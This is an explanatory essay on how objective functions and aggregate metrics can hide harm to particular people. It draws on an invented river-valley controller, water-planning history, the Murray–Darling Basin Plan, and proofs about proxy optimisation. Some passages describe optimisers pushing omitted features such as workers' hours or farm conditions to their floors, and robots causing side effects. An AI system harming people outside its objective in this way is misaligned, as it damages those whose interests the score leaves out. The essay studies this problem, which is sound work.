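# How objective functions weigh particular human interests against aggregate system metrics

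## What an objective function is, and three ways it can lose someone's interest

An objective function is a formula that gives each possible outcome a score. Automated systems that manage rivers, power grids or workforces estimate the outcome of each available action, score it, and take the action with the highest score. When a system serves many people, its designers often use an aggregate metric as the score. This is a single number computed over the whole system, such as total output, average reliability or the variance of demand. A particular interest is what an outcome means for one identifiable person, farm, crew or place. An aggregate metric can overlook a particular interest, since total farm output can hold steady or rise while one of the farms fails. Water planners were arguing about this problem in the 1960s, and AI researchers came to a version of it about fifty years later.

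### Features, constraints and the optimiser

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the simplest kind of machine for playing chess or checkers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The programmer picks a few measurable quantities, such as the value of pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, and gives each a numerical weight. The machine calculates the weighted score of every legal move and plays the one with the highest.

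Each of those measurable quantities is a feature. The rules of the game are constraints: they settle which moves the machine may consider at all. The procedure that searches the permitted moves for the best score is the optimiser. The whole arrangement fits in one line:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in F} S(x)$$

Here *x* is an outcome, described by its features, and *F* is the set of feasible outcomes, meaning those that satisfy every constraint. The objective function *S* scores each outcome, and the optimiser picks *x\**, the feasible outcome with the highest score.

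Whatever people care about can affect that choice only through *S* or *F*. If a water utility includes mains pressure in *S*, low pressure lowers the score, but large enough gains on other measures will make up for it. If the utility makes a minimum pressure part of *F*, the optimiser discards every outcome below the minimum, however well it would have scored.

*S* rarely includes everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the gap with two functions. True utility is the score an outcome would get if everything people care about counted. The proxy is the objective the machine receives, and it covers only some of those features. Their example is a service that ranks posts for its users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of what people see, and the well-being of the community. Revenue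 is easy to measure, quality and variety take money and effort, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer puts revenue and engagement quality into the proxy and omits variety and well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the optimiser can raise revenue by sacrificing the omitted features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, it eventually leaves people worse off than when it started.

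### One controller for a valley

The example here is an invented river valley where a single automated controller runs the reservoir, canals and power lines. It supplies a town, a large estate with orchards and a packing shed, and a small farm at the far end of the canal. The seasonal crew that comes each year to pick the estate's fruit also depends on this supply for its work. The designers score the controller on aggregate stability, which means the score is higher when the valley's total deliveries of water and power vary less from week to week. A controller that delivered nothing would score perfectly, so the designers also require it to deliver a set amount over the season. That requirement is a constraint, as is the size of the reservoir.

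Designers use aggregates like this one partly because they can measure them. A gauge at the dam and a meter at the substation give the valley's totals, but no instrument measures what a lost week means to a fruit picker. Designers also use them because everyone depends on the shared system. If the reservoir runs dry or the grid collapses, the farm and the crew suffer along with the town.

### Averaged away, omitted, outweighed

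An objective averages an interest away when the interest enters the score only through a total. Suppose that in a dry fortnight, when the estate could use more water, the controller closes the farm's gate and sends the farm's share to the estate. The farm loses its crop, and the estate gains only a little. The meters record every litre, but only the sum enters the score. If the farm gets *d* litres less and the estate *d* litres more, the sum is unchanged, for any *d* up to the farm's whole share. Because the score doesn't distinguish the farm's water from the estate's, the controller favours the estate just because its intake is nearer the reservoir and slightly easier to keep level.

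An objective omits an interest when none of its terms refers to that interest. The crew wants paid hours, but the controller has no figure for them. On hot afternoons, when the town's demand for power peaks, the controller levels the total by cutting supply to the packing shed. Fruit spoils without cooling, so the estate stops picking at noon and sends the crew home without pay for the rest of the day, yet the score goes up. Splitting the valley's totals into smaller shares would not reveal the harm, because no total includes the lost hours.

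An interest is outweighed when the objective counts it separately and in full, but the controller still chooses against it because other interests add up to more. Suppose the designers now meter each gate, interview the crew, and give lost crops, lost pay and poor water pressure each a price and a term in the score. In another hot week, the controller can either cut the packing shed again or slow the town's pumps for a few evenings. The score includes all of the crew's lost pay, but the tiny nuisances to thousands of households add up to more, so the controller cuts the shed and the crew goes home. The controller would now have spared the crew if it could have done so without making anyone else worse off, which it had no reason to do while the score omitted their hours. Whether the crew has been wronged is a moral dispute, since people who defend totals will reply that thousands of small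 losses are losses too.

Averaging and outweighing are easy to confuse, because large quantities can also outweigh small ones in a total. If a controller maximises tonnes of fruit, and the farm loses a few tonnes so that the estate can gain a few more, either description seems to fit. A workable test is whether any part of the score reflects that the lost tonnes were a family's whole income. If none does, the objective has averaged the interest away. If a term does reflect it and the decision still goes against the farm, other people's gains have outweighed the interest.

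### Earlier statements of the problem

A warning in Wiener's article applies mainly to omission. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The factory owner chose the objective and bears the loss himself, so he will eventually see the mistake in his accounts. In the valley, the crew bears the loss from an objective the designers chose, and nothing in the ordinary running of the system alerts the designers to that loss.

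*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the AI field its usual name for this kind of harm, "negative side effects". A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase standing in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a real environment contains so many things the robot could damage that listing them all may not be feasible. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment therefore gives no weight to the rest, and even a tiny gain on the task can justify major damage elsewhere. The paper adds that a side effect everybody likes needs no preventing, and that designers really want to avoid negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on other people.

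They also suggest penalising change in general, for instance by comparing what happens under the machine's plan with what would have happened had it stayed passive. They warn that the result may depend heavily on how the designer represents the state of the world. In the valley, for example, a penalty on changes in flows and loads would give the farm some protection, because the controller would now be penalised for closing its gate. The same penalty would not directly protect the crew, because the designer's description includes only flows and loads.

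Water planners had to decide what to count and how to weigh it. Historically, their main objective was economic efficiency, which they judged by benefit-cost analysis. Biswas (1973), in *Socio-Economic Considerations in Water Resources Planning*, lists regional income redistribution, environmental quality and social well-being as objectives added later, in that order. Much of the new thinking came from the Harvard Water Program, which the political scientist Arthur Maass directed from 1955 to 1965. According to the Harvard Gazette (2004), the program pioneered the use of computers to build complex models of river systems, so that planners could coordinate power, flood control, irrigation, city supply, navigation and recreation. *Socio-Economic Simulation for Water Resource System Planning* (1969) credits the group with the first computer simulation of a simplified river basin.

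People in the field came to distinguish Harvard's "multiobjective" analysis from "multipurpose" planning, as an interviewer does in *Water Resources People and Issues*, a set of oral histories from the US Army Corps of Engineers. A multipurpose dam can generate power, control floods and irrigate fields while its planners still reduce all of these to one figure for national income. Multiobjective planners also appraise the dam against other objectives, such as raising incomes in a poor region. Maass wrote in 1966 that the word "benefit" "has no meaning by itself, but only in association with an objective", a passage reproduced in *There is no such thing as a secondary benefit* (2014). On this view, analysts who list help for poor farmers under "secondary benefits" have already taken efficiency as the objective.

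### Why each loss needs its own repair

A federal task force recommended in 1969 that American water agencies plan for four objectives: national income, regional development, the environment and social well-being. *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, welcomed the wider view but noted that there were no accepted procedures for measuring the three newer objectives, and that even with measurements, nobody would know how to weight them. These problems are separate, because solving the measurement problem brings omitted interests into the objective but doesn't settle what happens when they conflict with larger ones.

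The total hides the small farm's interest, but most of the data needed to account for it already exist. The designers need to keep each member's deliveries separate and score them with a formula that depends on who gets what. They also need some idea of how much a given shortfall harms each member, since losing the same number of litres can harm some members more than others.

The same formula would not help the crew while the score omits their hours, because a rule that always helps the worst-off member can only choose among the members on its list. Letting the machine learn its own weights doesn't solve this either. Wiener described checkers programs that study past games and reweight their factors to match the winning games. These programs could beat the person who programmed them, but their list of factors stayed fixed.

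American irrigation policy is a real example. Maass wanted planners to count redistribution alongside efficiency, with Congress setting the rate of exchange between them. The economist Robert Haveman agreed that redistribution mattered, but in *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Haveman (1967) complained that Maass tracked only who received a project's benefits and neglected the other ways public spending redistributes income. Haveman cited an estimate by George Tolley that the federal program to irrigate the West had displaced about $500 million of farm production in the South, or one in twenty southern farm workers. Those workers lived far from the dams and received nothing from them, so a redistribution term that tracked only the projects' benefits would have missed their losses, whatever its weight. The figure rests on one study and was cited by a critic making a case, but the accounting problem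 doesn't depend on the exact number.

Once larger sums outweigh the crew's pay, a more exact estimate of their lost wages mostly confirms that the town's total is larger. Only a change in the rule of exchange can alter the result, either by giving the crew's losses a heavier weight or by guaranteeing a minimum, which moves the question from *S* to *F*. A heavier weight may still not be enough. Haveman reports a study by A. Myrick Freeman that weighted gains and costs by income class. The irrigation projects in Freeman's sample did move income in the intended direction, but the redistribution fell far short of making up for their shortfall in efficiency. Haveman counted this against the projects. His judgment seems reasonable on his figures, and an interest may be outweighed simply because it is smaller.

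*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) argues, in discussing AI assistants, that a single score is generally a valid guide only when the objectives are measurable, comparable on a common scale, stable across contexts, and legitimate to trade against each other. A weighted sum assumes that a gain elsewhere can make up for any loss, which the paper denies is always true. For example, a helpful answer does not make a breach of someone's privacy acceptable. The crew's unrecorded hours fail the measurability condition, which more fieldwork can fix. But if the valley has no right to trade the crew's pay for the town's comfort, the objection is about legitimacy, which a survey cannot settle.

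Someone then has to decide what may be traded and at what rate, and planners found this discouraging. *Resources* warned that with four objectives and no agreed weights, nobody could rank projects unambiguously, which left special interests more room to manipulate the result than the single income test had. An interviewee in the US Army Corps of Engineers histories recalled that the Bureau of the Budget would accept only the national economic objective. Haveman doubted that Congress could keep to any rate of exchange for long, and there was a precedent for his doubt. The Senate had once resolved that its own committees should prescribe the criteria for evaluating water projects, but it could not agree on any. In the next Congress, the agencies were told to supply figures on a wide variety of criteria, from which Congress would choose.

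## How a steady total can hide or cause instability for its members

The controller in the valley example earns a higher score when the valley's total deliveries vary less. The usual measure of such variation is the variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the quantity itself. When a total is the sum of several members' shares, its variance is

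$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(X_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)$$

where *X<sub>i</sub>* is the amount that member *i* receives in a given period. The covariance of two members is positive if they tend to do well and badly together, negative if one tends to gain when the other loses, and zero if they are independent. A total can therefore hold steady while every member's share swings widely. This happens when there are many members whose swings are unrelated. It also happens when the members' swings offset each other, which a controller can bring about on purpose.

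### A hundred farms

If a hundred farms have independent incomes with the same average, and each farm's income has a standard deviation of 40% of that average, the standard deviation of their total income is only 4% of the average total. Because the incomes are independent, every covariance is zero, and the variance of the total is a hundred times the variance of one farm's income. The standard deviation of the total is therefore only ten times one farm's, while the average total is a hundred times one farm's average.

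If incomes follow a bell curve, about sixteen of the hundred farms earn less than 60% of their usual income in an ordinary year, and about two earn less than a fifth of it. The next year, the sixteen are mostly different farms. But the district's total income strays more than a tenth from its average only about once in eighty years.

Farms on one river are not really independent, because a drought hits all of them. Suppose every pair of farms has the same correlation *ρ* (covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1), and each farm's standard deviation is a fraction *c* of its average income. The total then varies, relative to its average, by

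$$c\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the total for a hundred farms varies by about 18%. Adding more farms hardly lowers this, because it can't fall below *c*√*ρ*, which is 17.9% here. So the total still reflects a drought shared by all the farms, but it barely reflects hailstorms, blocked channels and closed gates, which hit one farm at a time.

The variation in the total is the right measure for some purposes. A treasury that taxes all hundred independent farms faces a risk of only 4%. The low figure also shows that the farms could protect one another, since each farm's income would vary by 4% if they pooled everything and split it equally. But the total is just as steady when they don't pool, and each family's income then varies by 40%.

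### Steadying the total at the farm's expense

Suppose the town in the valley uses 80 units of water in a mild week and 100 in a hot one, and that the two kinds of week are equally common. If the controller sends the small farm 10 units every week, the total for town and farm is 90 in mild weeks and 110 in hot ones. If it instead sends the farm 100 units minus whatever the town uses, the total is 100 every week, but the farm gets 20 units in mild weeks and nothing in hot ones.

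The farm averages 10 units a week under both plans, so the designers' requirement to deliver a set amount over the season rules out neither. The plan with the steady total scores higher. In the formula, the town and the farm each have a variance of 100, and their covariance is −100, so the variance of the total is 100 + 100 − 200 = 0.

The controller could also pass on only part of the town's swings. If it passes on a fraction *k*, the farm's standard deviation is 10*k* units and the total's is 10(1 − *k*). At one half, both are 5. Every increase in *k* up to 1 improves the score, so the objective favors passing on the full swing. A swing of 10 units is a ninth of the town's average supply but all of the farm's. The farm goes dry in the hot weeks, when its crop needs water most.

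When demand swings and supply does not, somebody has to go short, and there are fair reasons for this plan to choose the farm. The town needs drinking water, and an orchard can die in one dry summer, but a farmer with annual crops can leave a field unplanted if warned early enough. A careful planner might therefore ask the farm to take the swings and pay it for doing so. But nobody can tell from the variance of the total whether the farm was paid or ruined, because it is zero in both cases.

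Something similar happens in the Murray–Darling Basin, the river system that drains much of inland south-eastern Australia, where a water market shifts water between users. Almond trees need water every year, while rice growers can skip a season. In *Independent assessment of social and economic conditions in the Murray–Darling Basin*, a panel reporting to the federal government (Sefton and colleagues, 2020) expected that almond growers could use about 180 gigalitres (180 billion litres) more as their existing trees matured. Other users, mostly in rice and dairy, would have to cut their use by the same amount. The panel also cited modelling by the government's agricultural economists in which water use in very dry years could fall by as much as 55% in dairy and 32% in rice, assuming faster climate change and further transfers of water to the environment.

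An irrigator who sells a year's water is paid for it, but the farm's hired workers are not. Moffatt and Nettle (2013), in *Innovative work*, studied the cotton workforce in the Lachlan and Murrumbidgee valleys, in the south of the Basin. During the long drought of the 2000s, irrigation there stopped and farms laid off skilled staff, whom they later struggled to get back. More than a quarter of the growers surveyed decided each season whether to plant cotton, based mainly on how much water was available. These growers pass swings in the river's water supply on to their workers, much as work-scheduling software can pass swings in customer demand on to shop staff.

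### Averages over time

An annual average is also a total, taken over weeks instead of farms. If the small farm gets its full supply in 49 weeks of the year and nothing in the three weeks of harvest, its reliability is 49/52, or 94%. It would also be 94% if the three dry weeks came in winter, when nothing is growing. The farm may lose its whole crop if the shortage comes at harvest but nothing if it comes in winter.

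Reliability is a better measure if it counts only the weeks when the crop needs water. If there are twelve such weeks, including those three, reliability over the growing season is 75%. Even this probably understates the loss, because the damage is not proportional to the missing water. If the fruit shrivels at the end, the water from the previous nine weeks is wasted too.

The same averaging affects seasonal workers. If the crew comes to the valley for six weeks of picking and loses three of those weeks, it loses half its pay for the season, though the interruption lasted only 6% of the year. Employment statistics can make such losses even harder to see, because analysts often count jobs in full-time equivalents, which *The Australian cotton industry*, a socio-economic study focused on 2022, defines as a group's total hours of work adjusted to full-time hours. Over a year, eight pickers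 who each work full-time for six weeks make up slightly less than one full-time equivalent. A reported loss of one full-time equivalent in a district could therefore be one farmhand's permanent job or the seasonal work of about eight pickers.

### Workers who have left by census day

A count can also miss seasonal workers altogether. Australia takes its census in August, and Moffatt and Nettle warn that the seasonal workers the cotton industry relies heavily on are unlikely to be present then. In their study, many of the growers' casual workers were backpackers, who move on when the work ends.

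Figures in Moffatt and Nettle show that a planner who used the 2011 census figure as the size of the cotton workforce in the two valleys would have been badly wrong. The census recorded only 73 people there who gave cotton as their industry. In 2013, the 24 growers who answered the survey had 97 paid employees between them, almost a quarter of them casuals. Seasonal absence cannot explain the whole gap. Many farms grow several crops, so their workers may have named another industry, and cotton was expanding quickly after irrigators received their full water allocation in 2012.

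The census omits these workers, much as the valley's score omits the crew's hours, so breaking the census down by town or occupation would still leave them out. If a water shortage cancelled next summer's picking, the count the following August could be unchanged.

### The Murray–Darling Basin Plan and who got paid

The Murray–Darling Basin Plan is a large case in which people argued over totals and local losses for more than a decade. This was public planning, not AI, and officials and ministers made the decisions, informed by models of the rivers and the economy.

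The Basin covers more than a million square kilometres and has about 2.4 million residents. By the early 2000s, farms and towns were taking so much water that the rivers and wetlands were in decline, and a long drought prompted governments to act. Under the 2012 Plan, they agreed to recover 2,750 gigalitres a year for the environment by transferring water from consumptive uses, such as irrigation, to the rivers. The Productivity Commission's *Murray-Darling Basin Plan* (2024) equates this to a cut of roughly 20% in the water available for consumptive uses. The Plan also sets sustainable diversion limits, which cap how much water users may take from each part of the system. These limits are constraints, like the minimum mains pressure discussed earlier.

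The government recovers water partly by buying entitlements (tradable rights to a share of the water) from holders who choose to sell. The sellers are paid, but a farmhand, a picker or the owner of the local tyre shop receives nothing from the sale because they held no entitlements. Any help for them has to come from another program.

The Murray–Darling Basin Authority (MDBA), the federal agency responsible for the Plan, knew about this gap. Farmonline's *Glyde*, an article about the agency's then head, reports that an MDBA review called on governments to help secondary businesses in towns with less water. He noted that this was outside the MDBA's control. RAMJO, a group of councils in the Riverina and Murray regions, complains that a focus on farms has ignored jobs in food processing, transport and farm services, along with shops, schools and sporting clubs. The current round of recovery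 has a Sustainable Communities Program, which MDBA's *2026 Murray–Darling Basin Plan Review* (2026) describes as funding to reduce the social and economic impacts on communities. Such funding may create new work in a town without compensating the people who lost jobs there.

### Basin figures and town figures

A regional total can hide a small town's losses partly because the town makes up so little of the total. If a town has one-thousandth of the Basin's jobs and loses 18% of them, employment across the Basin falls by less than 0.02%, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

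The Queensland Farmers' Federation, in *The Murray-Darling Basin Plan must be changed to save Queensland towns*, quotes an MDBA report as predicting that Dirranbandi, a small cotton town in southern Queensland, would lose 18% of its employment and 23% of its farm-sector jobs. For neighbouring St George, the predicted loss was 9%. The MDBA's list of the communities that water recovery would affect most also included tiny Collarenebri and the regional centre of Moree, both across the border in New South Wales, along with Bourke, Warren, Wee Waa and a few others. Size alone therefore did not keep a town off the list.

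The MDBA had therefore studied individual towns in the north, but it evaluated the Plan as a whole at the Basin scale. Its *2025 Review of the social and economic impacts of the Basin Plan* did not estimate effects on individual communities, and the agency acknowledges that the review does not capture the wide range of local experience. Regional Development Australia - Northern Inland had raised this problem in *Socioeconomic impacts of the Murray Darling Basin Plan*, which reports concern that harm to small, irrigation-dependent towns is overlooked in a broad macroeconomic view. The organisation wanted to know, for example, how many jobs Mungindi or Wee Waa would lose.

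Even the supporting data were more limited for the north. After Sefton's panel found that a national paper on water markets had too little information about the northern Basin, MJA's *Northern Basin supplementary commentary* added what existing data allowed. MJA lacked the time and budget for a full separate study.

Town figures do not necessarily show that the Plan caused a town's troubles. Sefton and colleagues concluded that drought has the greatest effect on prosperity in water-dependent towns, and that water recovery adds to the damage. Commodity prices, trade barriers and exchange rates also matter. The panel met businesses that were doing well, mostly in larger places with more varied economies or in districts where irrigation had expanded. It accepted that the reforms had benefited the country overall, but said that policies focused on those gains "have not dealt fairly with those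 left behind", a criticism that is compatible with all the Basin-wide figures.

### Why the northern target fell from 390 to 320 gigalitres

When governments adopted the Plan in 2012, they recognised that they did not know enough about the northern Basin. The MDBA promised to review the northern recovery target of 390 gigalitres a year and spent four years doing so.

In *The Northern Basin review*, the Murray-Darling Basin Authority (MDBA) says it tried to separate the effects of water recovery on northern communities from those of other long-term changes, such as new farm technology, population shifts, floods and droughts. It then compared the outcomes for businesses, communities and the environment under different recovery targets. The Dirranbandi estimates show that the job modelling covered both farm employment and total town employment, so it could include the effect of farms spending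 less in local shops. In an outside review for the MDBA, *Final Review Report For the Murray-Darling Basin Authority (MDBA)*, Blackwell, McFarlane and Stayner judged the social and economic modelling extensive and noted that an interim summary set out its key assumptions and results.

The agency recommended a target of 320 gigalitres, and the government adopted it in 2018. Farmonline reported that, according to the MDBA's modelling, the change would save about 200 jobs in the northern Basin. Other jobs would still be lost, particularly around St George and Dirranbandi, where most of the remaining water recovery was planned.

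Those two numbers imply that 350 million litres a year were left with water users for each job saved (70 gigalitres divided by 200 jobs). The ministers did not set out to trade water for jobs at that rate, and they had other reasons for the change, including a set of promised environmental works, but the rate makes the trade-off explicit. It also depends heavily on the figure of 200 jobs, which does not measure how many people held those jobs or for how many weeks of the year. If much of the work was seasonal, the number of people affected could be several times larger.

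### The environmental case against the cut

The 70 gigalitres had been meant for rivers and wetlands, which people also depend on. The MDBA's own review found that heavy extraction had harmed farms, businesses and Aboriginal communities as well as birds, fish and trees. So the decision favoured people who gain from irrigation over both the environment and other people who rely on a flowing river, many of them downstream.

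In return for the lower target, the federal, New South Wales and Queensland governments committed to six measures known as the Northern Basin Toolkit. These were meant to improve environmental results without recovering more water, for instance by protecting flows from pumping and removing barriers to fish. The Inspector-General of Water Compliance's *Northern Basin Toolkit Inquiry Report* (2026) examined what had happened to those commitments.

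The four policy measures largely worked. By February 2025, the governments had recognised more than 480 gigalitres of environmental water moving across the border from Queensland into New South Wales, and managed flows had supported the best waterbird breeding at Narran Lakes in a decade. The construction projects went badly, although they received all of the program's dedicated money. One was supposed to reconnect 2,135 kilometres of waterways for fish. The planners later reduced this to 589 kilometres, and by the time of the inquiry only 64 kilometres were complete, 3% of the original promise. In the Gwydir valley, a project with more than $37 million committed had not secured any of the land access it needed to send water onto the floodplain. A plan to refurbish weirs in Queensland ranked fifth among 27 proposals and had strong local support, but it never received approval.

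The order of events explains much of this. The states secured the 70 gigalitres by promising to carry out the measures, and the water was back in use before governments had finalised the project agreements. After that, the states faced no meaningful consequence for failing to deliver. By contrast, the Plan's adjustment mechanism lets governments substitute approved works for some water recovery, but requires them to recover more water if the works aren't completed. The Inspector-General of Water Compliance found that the Toolkit had no such safeguard, so the environment was worse off when projects failed.

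Several agencies disputed this account, arguing that the Toolkit complemented the lower target but was not a condition of it, and that 320 gigalitres by itself met the law's test of an environmentally sustainable level of extraction. The inquiry accepted that the measures were never a litre-for-litre substitute, but pointed to a note in the Plan stating that the new limit was based partly on the Toolkit commitments. I find it hard to see how the agencies' point answers the complaint, because a promise can be a reason for a decision without being a legal condition of it.

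Whether 320 gigalitres is sustainable is a separate dispute. Carmody (2026), South Australia's river commissioner, insists in *Submission Responding to the 2026 Murray-Darling Basin Plan Review Discussion Paper* that the diversion limits must reflect an environmentally sustainable level of take. Bulling (2026), writing for an environmental law group, notes in *Water Act review* that in 2019 a South Australian royal commission found serious legal and scientific problems with the original Plan. If the starting target was too low, cutting it further took water from rivers that already had too little.

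### The dispute over job figures

Local figures published without a total can also obscure a problem. In 2018 the MDBA released profiles of 40 communities in the southern Basin as separate files with no overall report. The New South Wales Irrigators' Council argued that this made it very hard to see the full extent of the losses or how unevenly they fell, and it added up the profiles to publish job totals of its own (NSWIC, 2023).

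The council added up a loss of 10,801.5 full-time equivalent jobs between the 2001 and 2016 censuses. In its modelling, the MDBA attributed 3,261 of them, or 30%, to water recovery and the rest to factors unrelated to the Plan. Quoting the council's total as jobs lost to the Plan therefore overstates the official estimate more than threefold. The MDBA's estimate depends on how well its model separated the effects of water recovery from those of drought and long-term changes in farming. Both numbers rely on censuses taken in August, which creates a problem for measuring seasonal work.

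The farm lobby's local evidence needs similar care. QFF reported that enrolments at Dirranbandi's state school had halved in a year as workers' families left, and argued that buybacks, unlike droughts, do permanent damage. Such a fall in enrolments is serious whatever caused it. But the contrast with drought is doubtful, because farms in the Lachlan and Murrumbidgee valleys were still short of the skilled workers they had laid off during the last drought.

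Critics have also challenged the cotton industry's job claims outside the Basin. Territory Rivers (2024) argues that most claims about cotton jobs in the Northern Territory are overstated, because most of the jobs would go to people who already had work there or to temporary workers from other states and countries. The first point is a good reason not to count every cotton job as a gain, or every lost job as a loss, since some laid-off workers find other jobs. The second depends on whose interests the analyst counts, because temporary workers add little to the Territory's permanent employment but need their wages as much as residents do.

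### The 2026 reviews

The law requires a review of the Plan every ten years, and the first is now under way. The MDBA consulted for twelve weeks, met about 2,900 people and received nearly 2,500 submissions. Its *Basin Plan Review Discussion Paper* drew on the earlier town reports for Collarenebri and Dirranbandi, which appear in its reference list. In June 2026 the agency published a summary of the responses, and it is due to give governments its recommendations by the end of the year.

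Respondents broadly agreed that managers should make better use of the water already recovered, but disagreed about recovering more. Some irrigators called their industry "the forgotten chapter" of the discussion paper. In Dubbo Photo News' *MDBA "wasting the community's valuable time": Healthy Rivers Dubbo*, the river group attacked the MDBA's head for reportedly wanting to move "beyond water recovery", and warned that the Darling and lower Murray would collapse without more water. Wentworth Group's *Blueprint for the next Murray Darling Basin plan* (2026) proposes that the next Plan protect and restore at least 60% of the Basin's wetlands.

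Meanwhile, governments are still recovering water under the existing Plan. By March 2026, they had recovered 221.2 gigalitres towards an additional target of 450. Projects under the adjustment mechanism were supposed to substitute for 605 gigalitres of water recovery, but some have been delayed or cancelled, and the MDBA has to work out how much more water governments owe as a result.

A separate review covers the Water Act, the law behind the Plan. Its interim report came out on 5 November 2026, and *Basin review names urgent reforms* (New England Times, 2026) gives February as the date for the final report. Bulling welcomed the review's support for environmental protection but objected that it had not yet addressed how officials set the original recovery targets.

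The Victorian Farmers Federation wants the Murray-Darling Basin Authority to publish draft recommendations, with their costs and expected impacts, before it sends its final advice to governments. The Riverina and Murray Joint Organisation also wants an assessment of regional and local impacts. If both requests were met, residents of a town like Dirranbandi could check the estimate for their town while they could still dispute it.

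## What optimisation does to features the objective omits

When an objective omits a feature, the optimiser can reduce that feature without lowering its score. Nobody need calculate the damage, so residents may have no estimate of their losses to dispute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimiser that keeps going will push every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, and they gave a condition under which this must cause serious harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first result but thinks the condition is the wrong one, and he doubts the usual remedies.

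### A world with scarce resources

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where true utility depends on every feature and the proxy on only some, two kinds of limit settle which states of the world are feasible:

$$F = \{\, s : c(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \ge b_i \ \text{for every feature } i \,\}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of feature *i* in state *s*. The cost function *c* compares the resources a state uses with those available, and states where *c* is above zero are not feasible. Feature *i* also cannot fall below a floor, *b<sub>i</sub>*. Raising any one feature alone raises both true utility and *c*, and it raises the proxy if the proxy covers that feature. The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the limits allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make no assumption about the route it takes.

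Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a numerical example of a ranking service whose designer counts revenue and engagement quality but omits variety and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. With 5 of each, true utility is 20, the highest the service can reach. If no feature can go below zero, an optimiser that maximises only the proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement quality, ends with about 7.1 of each and no variety or community well-being. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1. They tried every pair of features as the proxy, and each time true utility eventually dropped below its starting level.

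### Why omitted features fall to their floors

Theorem 1 covers any optimiser that settles on a final state. In that state, every omitted feature sits at its floor.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the valley's controller has chosen the plan with the best possible score, and the picking crew still has some paid hours, which the score omits. Because every feature uses some resources, cutting those hours slightly would free a little power without changing the score. Using that power for something the score includes would then raise the score without exceeding the available resources, so the first plan wasn't the best. The same argument applies to every omitted feature that is still above its floor.

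Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that it may not even be bad. Neth gives an example where it isn't bad. Suppose two features use resources at the same rate, but one contributes twice as much to true utility. Optimising a proxy that includes only the more valuable feature would put all the resources into it, and so would optimising true utility. Omitting features does harm when the best allocation would have given them some resources.

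### Reliability and small farms

Another of Neth's examples has two features, happiness and beauty, and it carries over easily to the valley. Let *x* be the measured reliability of supply and *y* the conditions on small farms, both in invented units. True utility is *x* + *y*, and the limits are

$$2^{x} + 2^{y} \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad y \ge 0$$

Each extra unit of either feature takes twice as many resources as the unit before. The best plan splits the 20 resources evenly, which gives about 3.32 of each feature and a true utility of 6.64. A controller that maximises reliability alone lets the farms fall to zero, and reliability and true utility both end at about 4.25.

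The effects along the way depend on the route. Suppose the valley starts at (3, 3) and the controller uses up spare resources before taking anything from the farms.

| Stage | Reliability | Farms | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources gone | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Back to the starting level | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Farms down by two thirds | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Highest reliability | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

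At first the controller does what its designers hoped, and true utility comes close to its maximum. The trades then get worse, until the farms lose two units for the final quarter-unit gain in reliability.

From a poorer start, (2, 2), the same controller raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. Utility reaches 6 on the way, at (4, 2), so the valley gains 0.25 instead of the 2 it would have gained if the controller had stopped there.

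### The compactness condition and two objections

Theorem 2 is about when optimising a proxy must be harmful. It concerns the set of states that reach a given level of true utility within the available resources, ignoring the floors for now. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require this set to be compact for every level, which means that it includes its edges and doesn't extend forever. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or fall below the chosen level.

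If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits a feature will leave true utility at or below any given level, however low, provided that the minimum value of an omitted feature is low enough. If the condition fails, this result isn't guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the amount of true utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it takes. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as a feature grows, pouring everything into a few features eventually becomes a bad trade. (Their proof also needs utility and cost to be sums of separate terms, one for each feature, and the cost of extra units not to dwindle to nothing.)

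Neth first objects that the condition is too weak to show that anyone is worse off. The reliability example satisfies it, yet from (2, 2) the valley gains, because conditions on the farms can't go below zero. If a farm could end the year in debt, and the floor were −2, the controller would carry on to (4.30, −2), taking another two units from the farms for about 0.06 of reliability and leaving true utility at 2.30. The theorem therefore describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and designers have to find out separately how low they are.

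He also objects that the condition is too strong, since it excludes any true utility that has a lower limit. Every feasible state is at least as good as that limit, and the set of feasible states extends without end towards smaller amounts. Neth puts *x* + *y* through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its rank, the best plan is still (3.32, 3.32), and the controller still ends in the corner. The condition no longer holds but the outcome is the same, so the condition cannot be what explains the harm.

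### People missing from a bargain

Neth offers two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. An optimiser that settles drives all the omitted features to their floors, so under this condition it must miss the best state. The condition is modest because people need to agree only on which outcomes are best, not on how much better one outcome is than another.

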